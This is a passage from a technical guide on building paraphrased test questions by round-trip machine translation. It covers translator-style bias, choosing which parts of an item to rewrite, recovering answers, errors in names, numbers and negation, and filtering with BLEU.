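Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, came across an effect of this kind while training models to reason in Greek. One of their tests was GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. They started with 250 problems that people had translated into Greek and added 1,095 translated by a commercial language model, leaving out translations that changed a number. The same model had written the worked mathematical solutions on which they trained their own models.

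| Model | Human-translated (% correct) | Machine-translated (% correct) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before Greek training | 95.6 | 90.7 | −4.9 |
| Trained on some of the reasoning examples | 94.0 | 95.1 | +1.1 |
| Trained on all of them | 93.6 | 95.3 | +1.7 |
| Trained on reasoning, then on general examples | 87.6 | 90.4 | +2.8 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that this pattern arose because training had accustomed their models to the translator's style of Greek, an advantage the base model lacked. Poor translations alone can't explain it, because they should have hurt every model. A difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems can't explain it either, because all four models answered the same ones. The effect was large enough to reverse a ranking. The model trained on all the reasoning examples was 2.0 points behind the base model on the human translations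 and 4.6 points ahead on the machine ones.

Contamination checks, which look for test questions in the training data, would not have caught this, because the training data contained text in a similar style but not the problems themselves. The human-translated problems exposed the effect.

The study translated in one direction only, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for English rewrites. The effect is probably smaller in English, because every major model has been trained on English in a huge range of styles. The risk is still worth avoiding, but choosing a translator from a different company than the tested model is not enough. The Greek-trained models picked up the translator's style from training text, and developers often train models on text written by other companies' models.

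The most reliable precaution is to compare the machine rewrites with a set of human paraphrases, even a small one. An easier check is to repeat the test with a second translator from an unrelated developer. If model A loses three points and model B loses six with one translator, but A loses six and B loses three with the other, the ranking depends on the translator, and the tester shouldn't report it as a difference in brittleness.

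### One rewrite or several

Testers who want several rewrites of a question can keep more than one candidate from each translation step or draw words at random. Bayer and colleagues mention work that replaced beam search with random sampling controlled by a temperature setting. The system keeps to the most likely words at a low temperature and chooses unusual ones more often as the temperature rises. Random sampling can also make the translations worse. Marmonier and colleagues found that it nearly doubled their translator's error score.

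Keeping only the best translation can lose information too. *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora* (2022) points out that beam search and the various sampling methods each consider only some of the possible pivot sentences. If S is the set they consider, the probability of a rewrite becomes

P_S(x′ | x) = Σ_{z in S} [P(z | x) / Z] × P(x′ | z), where Z = Σ_{z in S} P(z | x)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities of the remaining pivot sentences add up to one, as if the others did not exist. The paper's example is about gender. Finnish, for instance, uses one pronoun, *hän*, for both "he" and "she". Suppose the Finnish translation of a sentence about a woman uses *hän* with probability 0.9 and "the woman" with probability 0.1, and that *hän* is translated back as "she" half the time. If both pivot sentences are kept, the rewrite loses the woman's gender 45 percent of the time.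 If only the more likely one is kept, this rises to 50 percent.

More candidate translations won't help much here, because the likely translation still dominates. If a question depends on who "she" is, a pivot language that marks gender is the better solution.

### What to record

Another team can repeat a round-trip test only if it knows exactly how the first team produced the rewrites. A test report should include:

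- the translator's full version name and, for an online service, the dates of use
- the complete prompt for each direction
- the decoding settings, meaning the beam size or temperature, any cut-off on unlikely words, the random seed, and whether reasoning was on
- the pivot language and the amount of text translated at a time
- every pivot sentence and every rewrite, including the rejected ones

The stored rewrites matter most, because settings alone may not reproduce them. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM toolkit that makes 68 kinds of change to test questions. The toolkit's rule-based changes gave identical output across 20 repeats. Tran does not promise the same for round-trip translation, because it relies on a language model, whose output can vary between runs. Online services can also change. Ciolino and colleagues published their code, but anyone who runs it today will get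 whatever system Google Translate now uses.

The record should also include default settings. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent four hours generating answers with reasoning switched off, in files labelled as having it on, because their software turned it off by default. Nothing crashed, and they noticed only because they reran a known baseline and an implausibly low 1.1 percent of answers lacked the requested format, compared with 24 percent earlier. A translator can also go wrong without crashing, and retranslating a few stored questions before each large run is a quick way to check.

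### A default set-up

For English questions, one round trip through German or French is a reasonable starting point, with the whole question translated at once. The translator should be strong in that language and have no known connection to any model under test. An open model is preferable if it translates well enough, because testers can keep a copy. They should take its most probable output, which gives one rewrite per question, and store everything. A second set of rewrites through Chinese or Japanese will show whether the result depends on the pivot. Testers should report the two sets separately, since a larger drop in scores on the second could come from more varied wording or from more translation mistakes.

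If most questions come back almost unchanged, the more distant pivot should become the main one. A tester who wants to find as many failures as possible, rather than estimate how common they are, can sample several rewrites of each question, though checking them takes extra work. If the test questions are in a language other than English, English is usually the natural pivot because translators have the most English text to learn from. Long translation chains and pivots with little training data belong in studies of translation itself, where the aim is to measure the damage they cause.

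## Deciding which parts of a test item to rewrite

A tester can send the question, the passage or the answer options through the translator, separately or together. The choice affects what the test measures and how the gold answer can become invalid.

### The question, the passage or both

Rewriting only the question is the simplest design. The passage still contains the answer word for word, so the gold answer stays correct unless the rewrite changes the question's meaning. The test measures whether the model can still answer the question when it is worded differently.

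Rewriting the passage alone tests whether the model can find the same fact when the text states it differently. The new passage may no longer support the gold answer, or may state it in words that don't match the recorded string.

If the tester rewrites both the passage and the question, the translator may use different words for the same thing in each. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, give an example from a test that changed only passages, in which "corn" became "maize" in the passage but stayed "corn" in the question. Most readers know that these words mean the same thing, but they may not recognize technical synonyms.

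Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, rewrote questions and passages separately and mixed them in different proportions to make training data. A tester can similarly rewrite the question, the passage or both, and compare the results. Suppose a model loses two points on rewritten questions, three on rewritten passages and nine when both change. The four points beyond the sum of the separate losses come from the combination, perhaps because the question and passage no longer share key terms.

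### How QANet found the answer again

*QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) rewrote SQuAD passages to get more training data for a question-answering system, but left each question unchanged "to avoid accidentally changing its meaning". It kept five translations of each sentence and translated each of those back five ways, which gave 25 candidates, then built a new passage by picking one candidate per sentence at random.

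The translator processes the answer like any other text, so it may replace words with synonyms, reorder them or render a name differently. When Wu and colleagues translated 2,694 SQuAD passages into Finnish and back, the answer string survived for only 8,075 of 12,723 questions, or 63 percent.

Yu and colleagues searched for the new answer by its spelling. Longpre and colleagues, who reused the method after first trying an exact match, describe it in more detail:

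1. Split the first and last words of the old answer into overlapping pairs of letters, so that "corn" becomes co, or, rn.
2. Do the same for every word in the rewritten sentence.
3. Score each word against the old first word and the old last word, using the Jaccard similarity J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. This is the number of pairs that two words share, divided by the number of different pairs they contain between them.
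4. Choose the stretch of text whose start and end words have the highest combined score, and discard the item if no score reaches a minimum.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the old answer was "Department of Pre-Professional Studies". The new sentence began "All departments in the College of Science" and ended "the Department of Preparatory Studies". Ignoring capitals, the main scores are:

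| Word in the new sentence | Match with "Department" | Match with "Studies" |
|---|---|---|
| departments | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0 |
| Department | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Preparatory | 3/16 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Studies | 0 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

The best stretch is "Department of Preparatory Studies", which becomes the new gold answer. The search worked, even though the translation changed the department's name. A tester who keeps this item has to score it against the new name, because the old one is no longer in the passage.

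The method fails when the spelling is a poor guide:

- **Synonyms.** "Corn" and "maize" share no letter pairs, so the method drops the item. It therefore tends to remove the answers that changed most.
- **Similar words elsewhere.** If "Department" had come back as "Division", the best starting point would have been "departments", and the answer would have covered nearly the whole sentence.
- **Numbers.** Suppose the answer is "1804" and the rewrite says only "a year later" after mentioning 1803. "1803" scores 0.5 against "1804", so a lenient minimum would make the wrong year the gold answer.
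- **Reversed names.** If "University of Vienna" becomes "Vienna University", the old last word comes before the old first word.

Searching for an answer by meaning instead of exact wording helps when the translation uses a synonym. García-Pablos, Perez and colleagues (2024), in *EuSQuAD*, translated SQuAD into Basque, translated each answer separately, and looked for the stretch of text whose vector was closest to the answer's. In checks of 200 items, this method located the answer correctly 77 percent of the time with one language model's vectors and 50 percent with another's, compared with 40 percent for an exact search. English should be easier, because Basque changes word endings much more, but an error rate anywhere near the better model's 23 percent would be too high for most measurements of brittleness.

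### Avoiding the search

Marking the answer before translation avoids the need to search for it in the translated text. In *Finnish SQuAD*, Nuutinen, Rastas and Ginter (2025) coloured the answers in a document and translated it with DeepL, which preserves formatting. They kept 97.2 percent of the question-answer pairs. Of 321 answers they checked, 87.2 percent were exactly right and 9.0 percent were too long, usually by one word.

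They also translated the Finnish back into English with the colours attached. In one passage, a description of Beyoncé as the "highest-paid performer in the world per minute" became "the world's highest paid performer by the minute". An exact search for the original phrase would fail, but the colour can still mark the answer. The full round trip still degraded the data somewhat. A model trained on the returned data scored 65.8 percent exact match on the original test questions, compared with 74.2 percent for one trained on the original data.

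Another method is to link each word to its translation and use the links to find the translated answer, as in *Automatic Spanish Translation of the SQuAD Dataset for Multilingual Question Answering* (2019). According to Nuutinen and colleagues, a manual check of that dataset found that half the answers had the wrong boundaries or position.

Testers can also leave the sentence containing the answer untouched and rewrite the rest of the passage. This preserves the answer string but tests only whether changes elsewhere distract the model. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead sent only the answer sentence through German and Chinese, and dropped the item if the answer string disappeared. They also required the sentence to share at least 75 percent of its content words with the question before the rewrite and at most 25 percent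 afterwards, so that a model could no longer find it by matching words. In a second dataset, they rewrote the question instead. In samples from both datasets, 76 of 80 questions were still answerable.

The last option is to accept any answer with the right meaning. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human verdicts on 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. That judge was better with numbers than with job titles. Exact match did badly partly because models added harmless extras, such as a percent sign. The passages were unaltered, so the study doesn't show how a judge would treat "Preparatory Studies" when the gold answer is "Pre-Professional Studies". Even a judge that accepts synonyms can't restore a fact that the translation removed.

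### The 2023 test on rewritten SQuAD passages

Wu and colleagues' main experiment shows how much these choices matter. They translated SQuAD passages sentence by sentence through twelve pivot languages with the open OPUS-MT translation models. They kept a passage only if, for at least one question, every recorded answer still appeared in it. The F1 score of RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on SQuAD, fell by 1.5 points on passages translated back from Spanish, 1.9 from German, 8.3 from Chinese and 19.2 from Hindi.

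This selection favoured slightly easier items. RoBERTa scored 93.1 on SQuAD's full development set, but between 94.0 and 95.3 on the original versions of the selected items. Wu and colleagues used the same items before and after rewriting, which avoided a misleading comparison.

They then sampled 247 items that RoBERTa had answered correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it, and asked people to answer from the new passage alone. People answered 66 correctly. On 13 of these, RoBERTa's answer was also reasonable, such as locating Kenya "on the equator" when the gold answer was "Africa". That left only 53 items, or 21 percent, as clear failures of the model. The annotators agreed only moderately, and the sample mixes all twelve languages, so the share could be quite different for a strong pivot such as German.

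A rewritten item can be valid but harder than the original. In one passage, Harvard's president died "a year later, in 1804". In the rewrite, he died a year after 1803, and 1804 became the date of a battle over the succession. The answer was still 1804, but a reader now had to work it out, and RoBERTa answered 1803.

To build a larger test, Wu and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo pick out valid failures from five of the pivot languages. On items people had already labelled, 69 percent of its picks from those languages were correct. The final set has 158 questions, and each of the five other models they tested lost at least 41 percent of its F1 score on it. ALBERT lost the least, falling from 92.6 to 54.2.

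Those losses show that other models often fail on the same items as RoBERTa. They don't measure how often paraphrasing makes a model fail, because the set contains only questions that RoBERTa had already failed after the rewrite. If the 69 percent holds for the whole set, about three items in ten are unfair to the model.

### Multiple-choice options

The cleanest way to test multiple-choice items is to rewrite the question and leave the options unchanged. Tran did this on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with small edits such as typos and doubled spaces. Only the question differed, so any change in the answer had to come from the edits. If the options change too, a model that ranks them by how probable their text is may switch answers because one option now has a more common wording.

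Copying the options works less well when they complete an unfinished sentence, because the end of the rewritten question may no longer fit them. The tester should then translate the question and options together, as *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) recommends. The paper found grammatical mismatches in benchmarks whose makers had translated the parts separately. In languages with grammatical gender, an adjective's ending can give away the right option.

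Translating the parts of an item separately can also erase the difference between options. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for translating each item in a single request. German, for example, uses "Sicherheit" for both "safety" and "security". If both words are options, both may come back as "security", and the question no longer has a single right answer. *UrduBench* (2026) describes a simple remedy, which is to join the question and its options into one text, translate it, and split it again with a program.

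Software can check that every option has come back in the right order, but it also needs to check the content. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, translated Chinese versions of 228 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark back into English. Every item had the expected four options, but when they compared the position of the gold answer in the Chinese and English versions, they found two mismatches. In both cases the Chinese dataset contained an entirely different question.

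### Tasks that compare two texts

In an entailment task, the model classifies a premise as implying a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither (neutral). Models tend to answer "entailment" when the two texts share many words. If both texts describe a vote as "postponed" and separate round trips change the word to "delayed" in only one of them, the texts share fewer words, which weakens this cue even though the relation between them is the same.

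*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) measured the effect on XNLI, a test set whose premises and hypotheses professional translators had translated separately from English into 14 languages. These translations were then machine-translated back into English. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary English scored 91.2 percent on the original test, 84.6 percent after a round trip through Spanish and 66.8 percent after one through Urdu. Across the 14 languages, it answered "neutral" 40.7 percent of the time, although only a third of the pairs were neutral.

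Adjusting the model to give each answer in the right proportion raised its average accuracy from 77.7 to 80.6 percent. Training it on English pairs whose two sides had been separately translated into Finnish and back raised the average to 82.3 percent.

Artetxe and colleagues attribute the excess of neutral answers to the lost word overlap. Mistranslation could also contribute, because a garbled hypothesis may really be neutral. A separate test in ordinary English supports the word-overlap explanation. The Finnish-trained model scored 80.6 percent on pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, while the ordinary model scored 64.9 percent. But the Finnish-trained model was worse at recognising opposites, scoring 56.6 percent against the ordinary model's 72.9 percent.

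A model that fails because it relied on shared words has a fault, but it may still understand the new wording of each text. Testers should therefore translate the two texts together, which helps keep their vocabulary consistent, and report the word overlap before and after. The same problem arises between a question and its passage, but Artetxe and colleagues found a smaller effect there. Training on Spanish round trips raised RoBERTa's average F1 on a machine-translated reading test only from 61.8 to 62.4.

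### What to rewrite and what to check

| Task | Part to rewrite | Check required |
|---|---|---|
| Question without a passage | Question | The gold answer is still correct |
| Extractive, testing the question | Question only | It still asks for the same answer |
| Extractive, testing the passage | Passage, with the answer marked | The marked words are right, and a person can answer from the new passage |
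| Extractive, testing distraction | All sentences except the one with the answer | Nothing new contradicts or competes with the answer |
| Multiple choice | Question only | The options still fit it, and exactly one is right |
| Multiple choice with sentence completion | Question and options together | The options are still distinct and in the same order |
| Entailment | Both texts together | The label still holds; compare word overlap before and after |

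## Errors the translation introduces: changed meaning, names, numbers and negation

Testers rely on the gold answer staying correct, whichever part of an item they rewrite. A translation error can make a different answer correct, leave the question with no answer, or reveal the answer.

### Word senses, grammar, idioms and omissions

The examples in this table are invented. Each shows a question that has come back as fluent English with a different meaning.

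| Error | Original question | Possible rewrite | Effect on the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged word senses | Who was Dickens's host in Boston? | Who was Dickens's guest in Boston? | A different person is correct |
| Lost pronouns | What did she leave him in her will? | What did he leave her in his will? | A different bequest is correct |
| Lost tense | Who led the party? | Who leads the party? | The former leader becomes wrong |
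| Changed question word | How long was the march? | How far was the march? | "Eleven days" no longer fits |
| Technical term | What was the defendant's plea? | What was the defendant's argument? | "Not guilty" no longer fits |
| Idiom | Which minister got the sack? | Which minister received the bag? | No minister fits |
| Omission | Who was the first woman to win the prize alone? | Who was the first woman to win the prize? | An earlier winner may be correct |
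| Addition | Who wrote *The Catcher in the Rye*? | Who wrote Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*? | The question contains the answer |

A host can come back as a guest because the French word *hôte* means both. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he", "she" and "it", and often leaves it out, so a question about a wife's will can come back as one about a husband's. Chinese verbs do not change with tense, so a question about the past stays in the past only if the Chinese translation marks the time in some other way. In each case, the system translating back into English has to choose one of the possible meanings.

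"How long" can ask about time or distance in English, but French normally uses different wording for each. If the French translation uses the wrong one, the error carries over when the question is translated back into English.

Technical terms can change meaning when they are translated using a related or more familiar sense. A French translation of "plea" as *plaidoyer*, a speech for the defence, would naturally be translated back as "argument". Idioms are distorted when only one of the two translations is literal. Two literal translations can restore the original, as happened with "tit for tat".

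A neural translator can omit or add content because it has no separate step to check that each source word has been translated. Human translators make such errors too. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined nine sets of professional translations from an annual translation contest and found added content in every set.

A general language model used as a translator can also fail outright. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had 16 open models rewrite sentences in eight ways, including round-trip translation. They counted an output as a failure if it was empty, cut short, unchanged, in the wrong language or mixed with the model's reasoning. The best model failed on 3.0 percent of outputs, and a smaller model from the same family failed on 35.5 percent, nearly always by writing in the wrong language. A short program can catch most of these failures, but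 not the errors in the table, because those rewrites look like ordinary questions.

### Numbers, dates and units

Number errors often leave the digits alone and change the words around them. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found several in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. These are from the German version:

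- "Every second glass costs only 60% of the price" became "each additional glass". At $5 a glass, ten glasses should cost $40, but the German version makes it $32.
- An orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon now cost "5 times less".
- A seller who decided to "round" all his prices to the nearest dollar now rounded them up, so that $2.30 became $3 instead of $2.
- "Tuesday" became "Thursday".

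Number formats also cause errors. German uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 1,500 becomes "1.500". If a translator converts "1,500 metres" into German correctly but copies the German figure back into English, the distance becomes one and a half metres. Peter and colleagues found the same problem in a widely used scoring program, which misread numbers in French answers. Correcting it raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the French problems by 10 points.

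Large numbers are risky with Chinese or Japanese as the pivot, because both languages count in units of ten thousand rather than a thousand, and a slip can change a figure tenfold. An all-numeric date such as 4/7/1976 could mean April or July, and translation may pick the wrong one. Even a sensible conversion of units can spoil a test item. If "How many miles is a marathon?" comes back as "How many kilometres is a marathon?", the gold answer of 26.2 is wrong, although a helpful human translator might well have made the same change.

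### Negation and quantifiers

One MGSM problem asked how many girls were "not in" the girl scouts, but the German version asked how many were in the girl scouts. The effect can be worse in a multiple-choice test. If "Which of these is not a mammal?" loses its "not", the gold answer becomes the only wrong option of the four.

Translation can change quantifiers, the words and phrases that express how many or how much, just as easily. *SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2021) collected examples from Google Translate in December 2020, with Chinese as the target language. In one English sentence, the death rate of children with symptoms of Covid-19 in China was 1 in 25,000, "30 times less" than that of the middle-aged. In the Chinese translation, it was 30 times the middle-aged rate. The original implies that about 1 in 830 middle-aged patients died, and the translation implies 1 in 750,000. In another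 sentence, "more than half a million of the 5.4 million children" became more than half of the 5.4 million.

The researchers also found that translation had dropped the "not" from a description of households "not containing only young people". The phrase is unusual, and translation tends to favour common wording, which may have contributed to the error.

Google Translate has changed a lot since 2020, so these examples are weak evidence of how often such errors happen now. But the sentences at risk are common. Cao and colleagues searched 3.8 million sentences from news, political debates and the web, and found that 17 percent contained a quantifier or a logical relation such as negation or inclusion. Testers can reread questions that contain either one, especially because automatic similarity scores often miss the difference between "at least" and "at most".

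### How names go wrong

Most factual questions depend on a name. Entity corruption occurs when the name of a person, place, organisation or work is altered, translated or missing after the round trip.

A translator may render a name literally. Conia, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of *The Catcher in the Rye*, whose Italian title is *Il giovane Holden*. Translated word for word, an Italian question about its plot becomes "What is the plot of *The Young Holden*?" This is fluent English, but no such book exists. A model may still recognise Holden as the novel's narrator and answer correctly. If it does not, it is marked wrong because of the translation.

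Names can also change when they pass through another script. Japanese spells foreign names by sound, and *Raito* can stand for "Wright", "Light" or "Right". For example, "What did Wright design in 1935?" could come back as "What did Light design in 1935?" A full name would make this less likely, because "Frank Lloyd Wright" probably appears many times in the translator's training data.

The most damaging error is replacing a name with another real name, because the new question may have its own valid answer. *Think Before You Link* (2026), a study of models that match names to database entries, describes a mistake that a translator could also make. Japanese newspapers shorten "the United States" to 米, which the model misread as a surname. It searched for "Mi surname" and never looked up the United States.

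The corrupted name can also be the answer itself. In a list of options, the right choice may then no longer name anything real.

### Why rare names and titles fail

A translation system learns names from parallel text. "Germany" appears next to "Allemagne" thousands of times, but the title of a minor novel may never appear, so the system has to translate its words separately. This works for "University of Vienna" but fails for many books and films, because publishers and distributors choose foreign titles to suit their market. For example, *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden* in Italian and *L'Attrape-cœurs* in French, and translating the English words would produce neither title.

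Conia and colleagues built the XC-Translate benchmark around such cases. They picked entities whose English names differ by at least half from their names in French, German, Italian and Spanish, and put them in simple English questions of fewer than 25 words. Human translators translated the questions into ten languages and listed every acceptable form of each name. A machine translation passes if it contains one of those forms.

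*SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that used the same benchmark the following year. The table gives averages over the ten languages. Wikidata is a public database that lists the names of things in many languages.

| System | Year | Help with the name | Names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 2024 | None | 17.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | None | 25.3% |
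| KG-MT, the researchers' own system | 2024 | Looks names up in Wikidata | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 2025 | Retrieves information itself | 45.3% |
| Best system not told which entity was meant | 2025 | Looks names up in Wikidata | 77.1% |
| Best system told which entity was meant | 2025 | Receives the Wikidata entry | 89.1% |

A general quality score barely reflects mistranslated names. GPT-4o with retrieval scored 91.7 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best system that had to identify the entity on its own got far more names right but scored only 91.8.

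Choosing a pivot language close to the source language helps only a little. GPT-4 got 27.8 percent of the names right in German and 28.5 percent in French, compared with 22.9 percent in Japanese and 19.9 percent in Chinese. Only Thai was much worse, at 5.4 percent.

Conia and colleagues chose the names for their difficulty and tested translation only out of English, so these figures do not mean that a round trip loses three quarters of names. A round trip can also restore a name when the first translation is wrong. Suppose the first system translates *The Catcher in the Rye* word for word into Italian. Italian readers would not recognise the book, but a second literal translation may well restore the English title. If the first system instead writes the correct title, *Il giovane Holden*, the English title returns only if the second system can also match the two titles. A better first system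 can therefore make the name less likely to survive the round trip, unless the second system is equally good.

More recent work suggests that rare entities are a general problem. *Think Before You Link* counted an entity as rare if it fell in the bottom 5 percent on any of 15 measures. The error rate was 31.1 percent for rare entities and 8.4 percent for the rest. *TailNLG* (2026), a benchmark in English, Italian and Spanish, found signs that machine translation and the editing that follows it also favour well-known entities. Kim and colleagues found name errors in human translations too, where they made up between 2.6 and 14.7 percent of all errors in the three contest sets that recorded them separately.

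A drop in accuracy on rare names is particularly hard to interpret. A model is likely to be less reliable on questions about an obscure novel than about a famous one, so a small change of wording may be enough to make it answer wrongly. But the translator is also more likely to have altered the obscure novel's title. Testers need to check that the names are intact before they attribute the drop to the model.

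### Protecting names

Most research on entity-aware translation is about putting the correct foreign name into the translation. Testers have an easier task, because they only need the English name to be unchanged after the round trip.

One way to preserve the exact spelling of names is to replace each one with a placeholder such as "X1" and put the name back after the round trip. However, this hides useful context. Nothing in "Who directed X1?" shows whether X1 is a film or an orchestra, and French uses different verbs for directing the two, so the question might come back as "Who conducted X1?" The translator may also drop or repeat the placeholder, and a program then can't determine where the name belongs.

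Testers can instead leave the name in the sentence and protect it, either by tagging it so that the translation software copies it unchanged or by instructing a language model not to change it. The translator can still use the name as context. However, not every translator supports such tags, and a language model may change the name anyway.

Both methods require a person or a program to find the names first. Singh, Goyal and Tiwary (2025), in *silp_nlp at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, report that an automatic name recogniser improved translations by GPT-4o and NLLB-200, but that the result depended heavily on the recogniser. Their GPT-4o system got only 13.5 percent of the contest's names right. A recogniser can easily miss titles that look like ordinary words, such as the films *Up* and *Her*. For a few hundred questions, marking the names by hand is probably quicker than correcting a program's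 mistakes.

A glossary gives the translator a list of names with their approved translations. A round trip needs one for each direction, so that *Il giovane Holden* turns back into *The Catcher in the Rye*. In *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation*, Xu reports that looking names up in Wikidata gave an improvement of up to 63 percentage points over systems that didn't.

Even so, the best system in the 2025 contest got about one name in nine wrong after receiving the correct entry. Conia and colleagues give two reasons. Some systems ignored a supplied name that looked nothing like the original and translated the original literally. Others used the right name but did not adapt it to the grammar of the sentence. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o checks its own translation for the name and for general quality, then revises it. The system scored 88.5 percent,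 close to the top, but each check requires another call to the model.

Training a translation system on a list of names seems to work poorly compared with giving it the correct name during translation. In *VerbaNexAI at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Peña Gnecco, Martinez Santos and Puertas (2025) added 240,432 pairs of names from Wikidata to the training data of an English-to-Spanish system, but it still got only 24.6 percent of names right.

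The remaining option is to translate the whole text, names included, and restore the names afterwards. Both translation steps then have the full context, but the tester has to find what each name turned into. *The Young Holden* and *The Catcher in the Rye* share only the word "the", so a search by spelling would fail. A program that matches names to database entries could link the two titles, but such programs are less reliable on rare names, which are the most likely to need repair. A person who has the original question can usually fix a single name quickly.

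All these methods narrow the test, because they keep the names unchanged and a model that relies on matching names can still match them. This limitation is usually acceptable. For a question set of ordinary size, testers can protect the names, check that each one is still there after translation, and repair the failures by hand. Discarding the failures instead would probably remove rare names more often than common ones and make the test easier.

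### How often errors occur now

The most direct recent evidence comes from Frank and Afli, who translated English text into Spanish, French, German, Turkish or Arabic, chosen at random, and back. They used a compressed version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, small enough to run on consumer hardware. Three people rated each of 100 rewrites from 1 to 5 for fluency and for quality, defined as how well the text was reworded without changing its meaning. Quality averaged 4.10, with a standard deviation of 1.16, and fluency averaged 4.40.

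The average quality was 3.63 with Spanish as the starting language. The Spanish sample had only 20 sentences and the raters agreed less, so the gap between the two languages is uncertain. The input came back unchanged in 5.51 percent of round trips, and many others changed it very little. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" came back as "A man is playing guitar."

An average of 4.10 is well above the 3 that Frank and Afli required for a rewriting method to enter their benchmark, but it doesn't give an error rate for a test with gold answers. Suppose one translator's rewrites are all slightly clumsy and rated 4, but none changes an answer. Another translator produces 95 perfect rewrites, rated 5, and five that reverse the meaning, rated 1. The second translator has the higher average, 4.8, but a flawless model would lose five points on its rewrites.

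The standard deviation does not show how many ratings were 1. An average of 4.10 with a standard deviation of about 1.16 could arise if 10 percent of the ratings were 1, 50 percent were 4 and 40 percent were 5, or if 12 percent were 2, 27 percent were 3 and 61 percent were 5. A low rating also does not always mean that the meaning changed, since the scale also covers how well the model carried out the rewriting. The 2018 crowd ratings, by contrast, had a separate category for rewrites that were not paraphrases.

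Direct counts of errors are more useful, but the available ones are small. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked a native Spanish speaker to check 30 texts that the language model Command R+ had translated from Spanish into English, and two contained errors. With so few texts, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 and 22 percent. The texts were explanations of answers to exam questions, which give a translator more chances to go wrong than a single question does. However, a round trip adds a second translation, which can introduce more errors.

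Human translations also contain errors. In the contest sets that Kim and colleagues examined, 19 to 87 percent of human-translated segments had at least one recorded error, though many of the errors were minor. In all three of the 2024 sets, the best machine translation scored higher than the human one.

The MGSM corrections show how much a few errors can lower a score. After Peter and colleagues fixed the reading of French numbers, their corrected questions raised GPT-5's French score by another 8.4 points, or 21 problems out of 250. Not all of this gain came from fixing translations, because they had also reworded 22 unclear English originals, which raised the English score by 2.0 points. Their method also favoured high scores, because they had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate any translated problem that most of the strong models failed, and repeated this or reworded the original if the models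 still failed.

A search of this kind finds only the errors that make models fail. It missed the change from "Tuesday" to "Thursday", which Peter and colleagues found only by reading the problem themselves. The sentence compared the day's walk with Monday's, and most models inferred the intended day and solved the problem correctly. The wrong weekday did less harm than the extra "times" in the price of an orange, though it looks like the more obvious mistake.

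## Filtering out rewrites that changed the meaning

Reading every rewrite is the surest way to find the bad ones, but few testers can do that for thousands of questions. Most rely on a filter, an automatic or human check that discards rewrites whose meaning seems to have changed. The filter may keep some bad rewrites, which make the model look worse than it is. It may also discard good ones, often the most thoroughly reworded, and losing them can make the model look better than it is.

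### What a rewrite has to keep

Testers need to decide what counts as a bad rewrite before choosing how to check for one. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how language models respond to typos, padding, paraphrases and other changes to test questions. It treats a changed question as equivalent if the gold answer is still correct and the question still contains the information needed to reach it.

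This criterion suits a round-trip test better than "means the same". If "Who wrote the 1851 novel *Moby-Dick*?" comes back without the year, it has lost information, but the answer is still Herman Melville. But a question about miles that comes back in kilometres fails, even though it means nearly the same.

The criterion would accept "Who wrote Salinger's novel *The Catcher in the Rye*?", so testers should also require that the rewrite not reveal the answer.

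### Word overlap

BLEU is the usual measure of overlap. It combines the shares of the rewrite's single words, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the original (p₁ to p₄):

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short rewrites. It equals 1 if the rewrite is at least as long as the original, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the original and c the number in the rewrite.

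Suppose "Which of these is not a mammal?" comes back as "Which of these is a mammal?" All 6 words of the rewrite occur in the original, as do 4 of its 5 two-word sequences, 2 of its 4 three-word sequences and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. BLEU's penalty for short output is 0.85, and the final score is 51.

The sentence about students' behaviour came back from German with its meaning intact, but only four of the rewrite's ten words ("we", "know", "it" and "change") match the original, and "we know" is the only two-word sequence the sentences share. Moon and colleagues used a smoothed version of BLEU, which prevents a single zero from making the whole score zero, and got 14.99. The same two sentences scored 98.07 out of 100 on sentence similarity.

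A tester who discards every rewrite that scores below 30 would therefore reject the good paraphrase and keep the question that lost its "not". Lowering the threshold to 10 would keep both. No minimum score can keep the paraphrase and reject the reversed question, because the reversed question scores higher.

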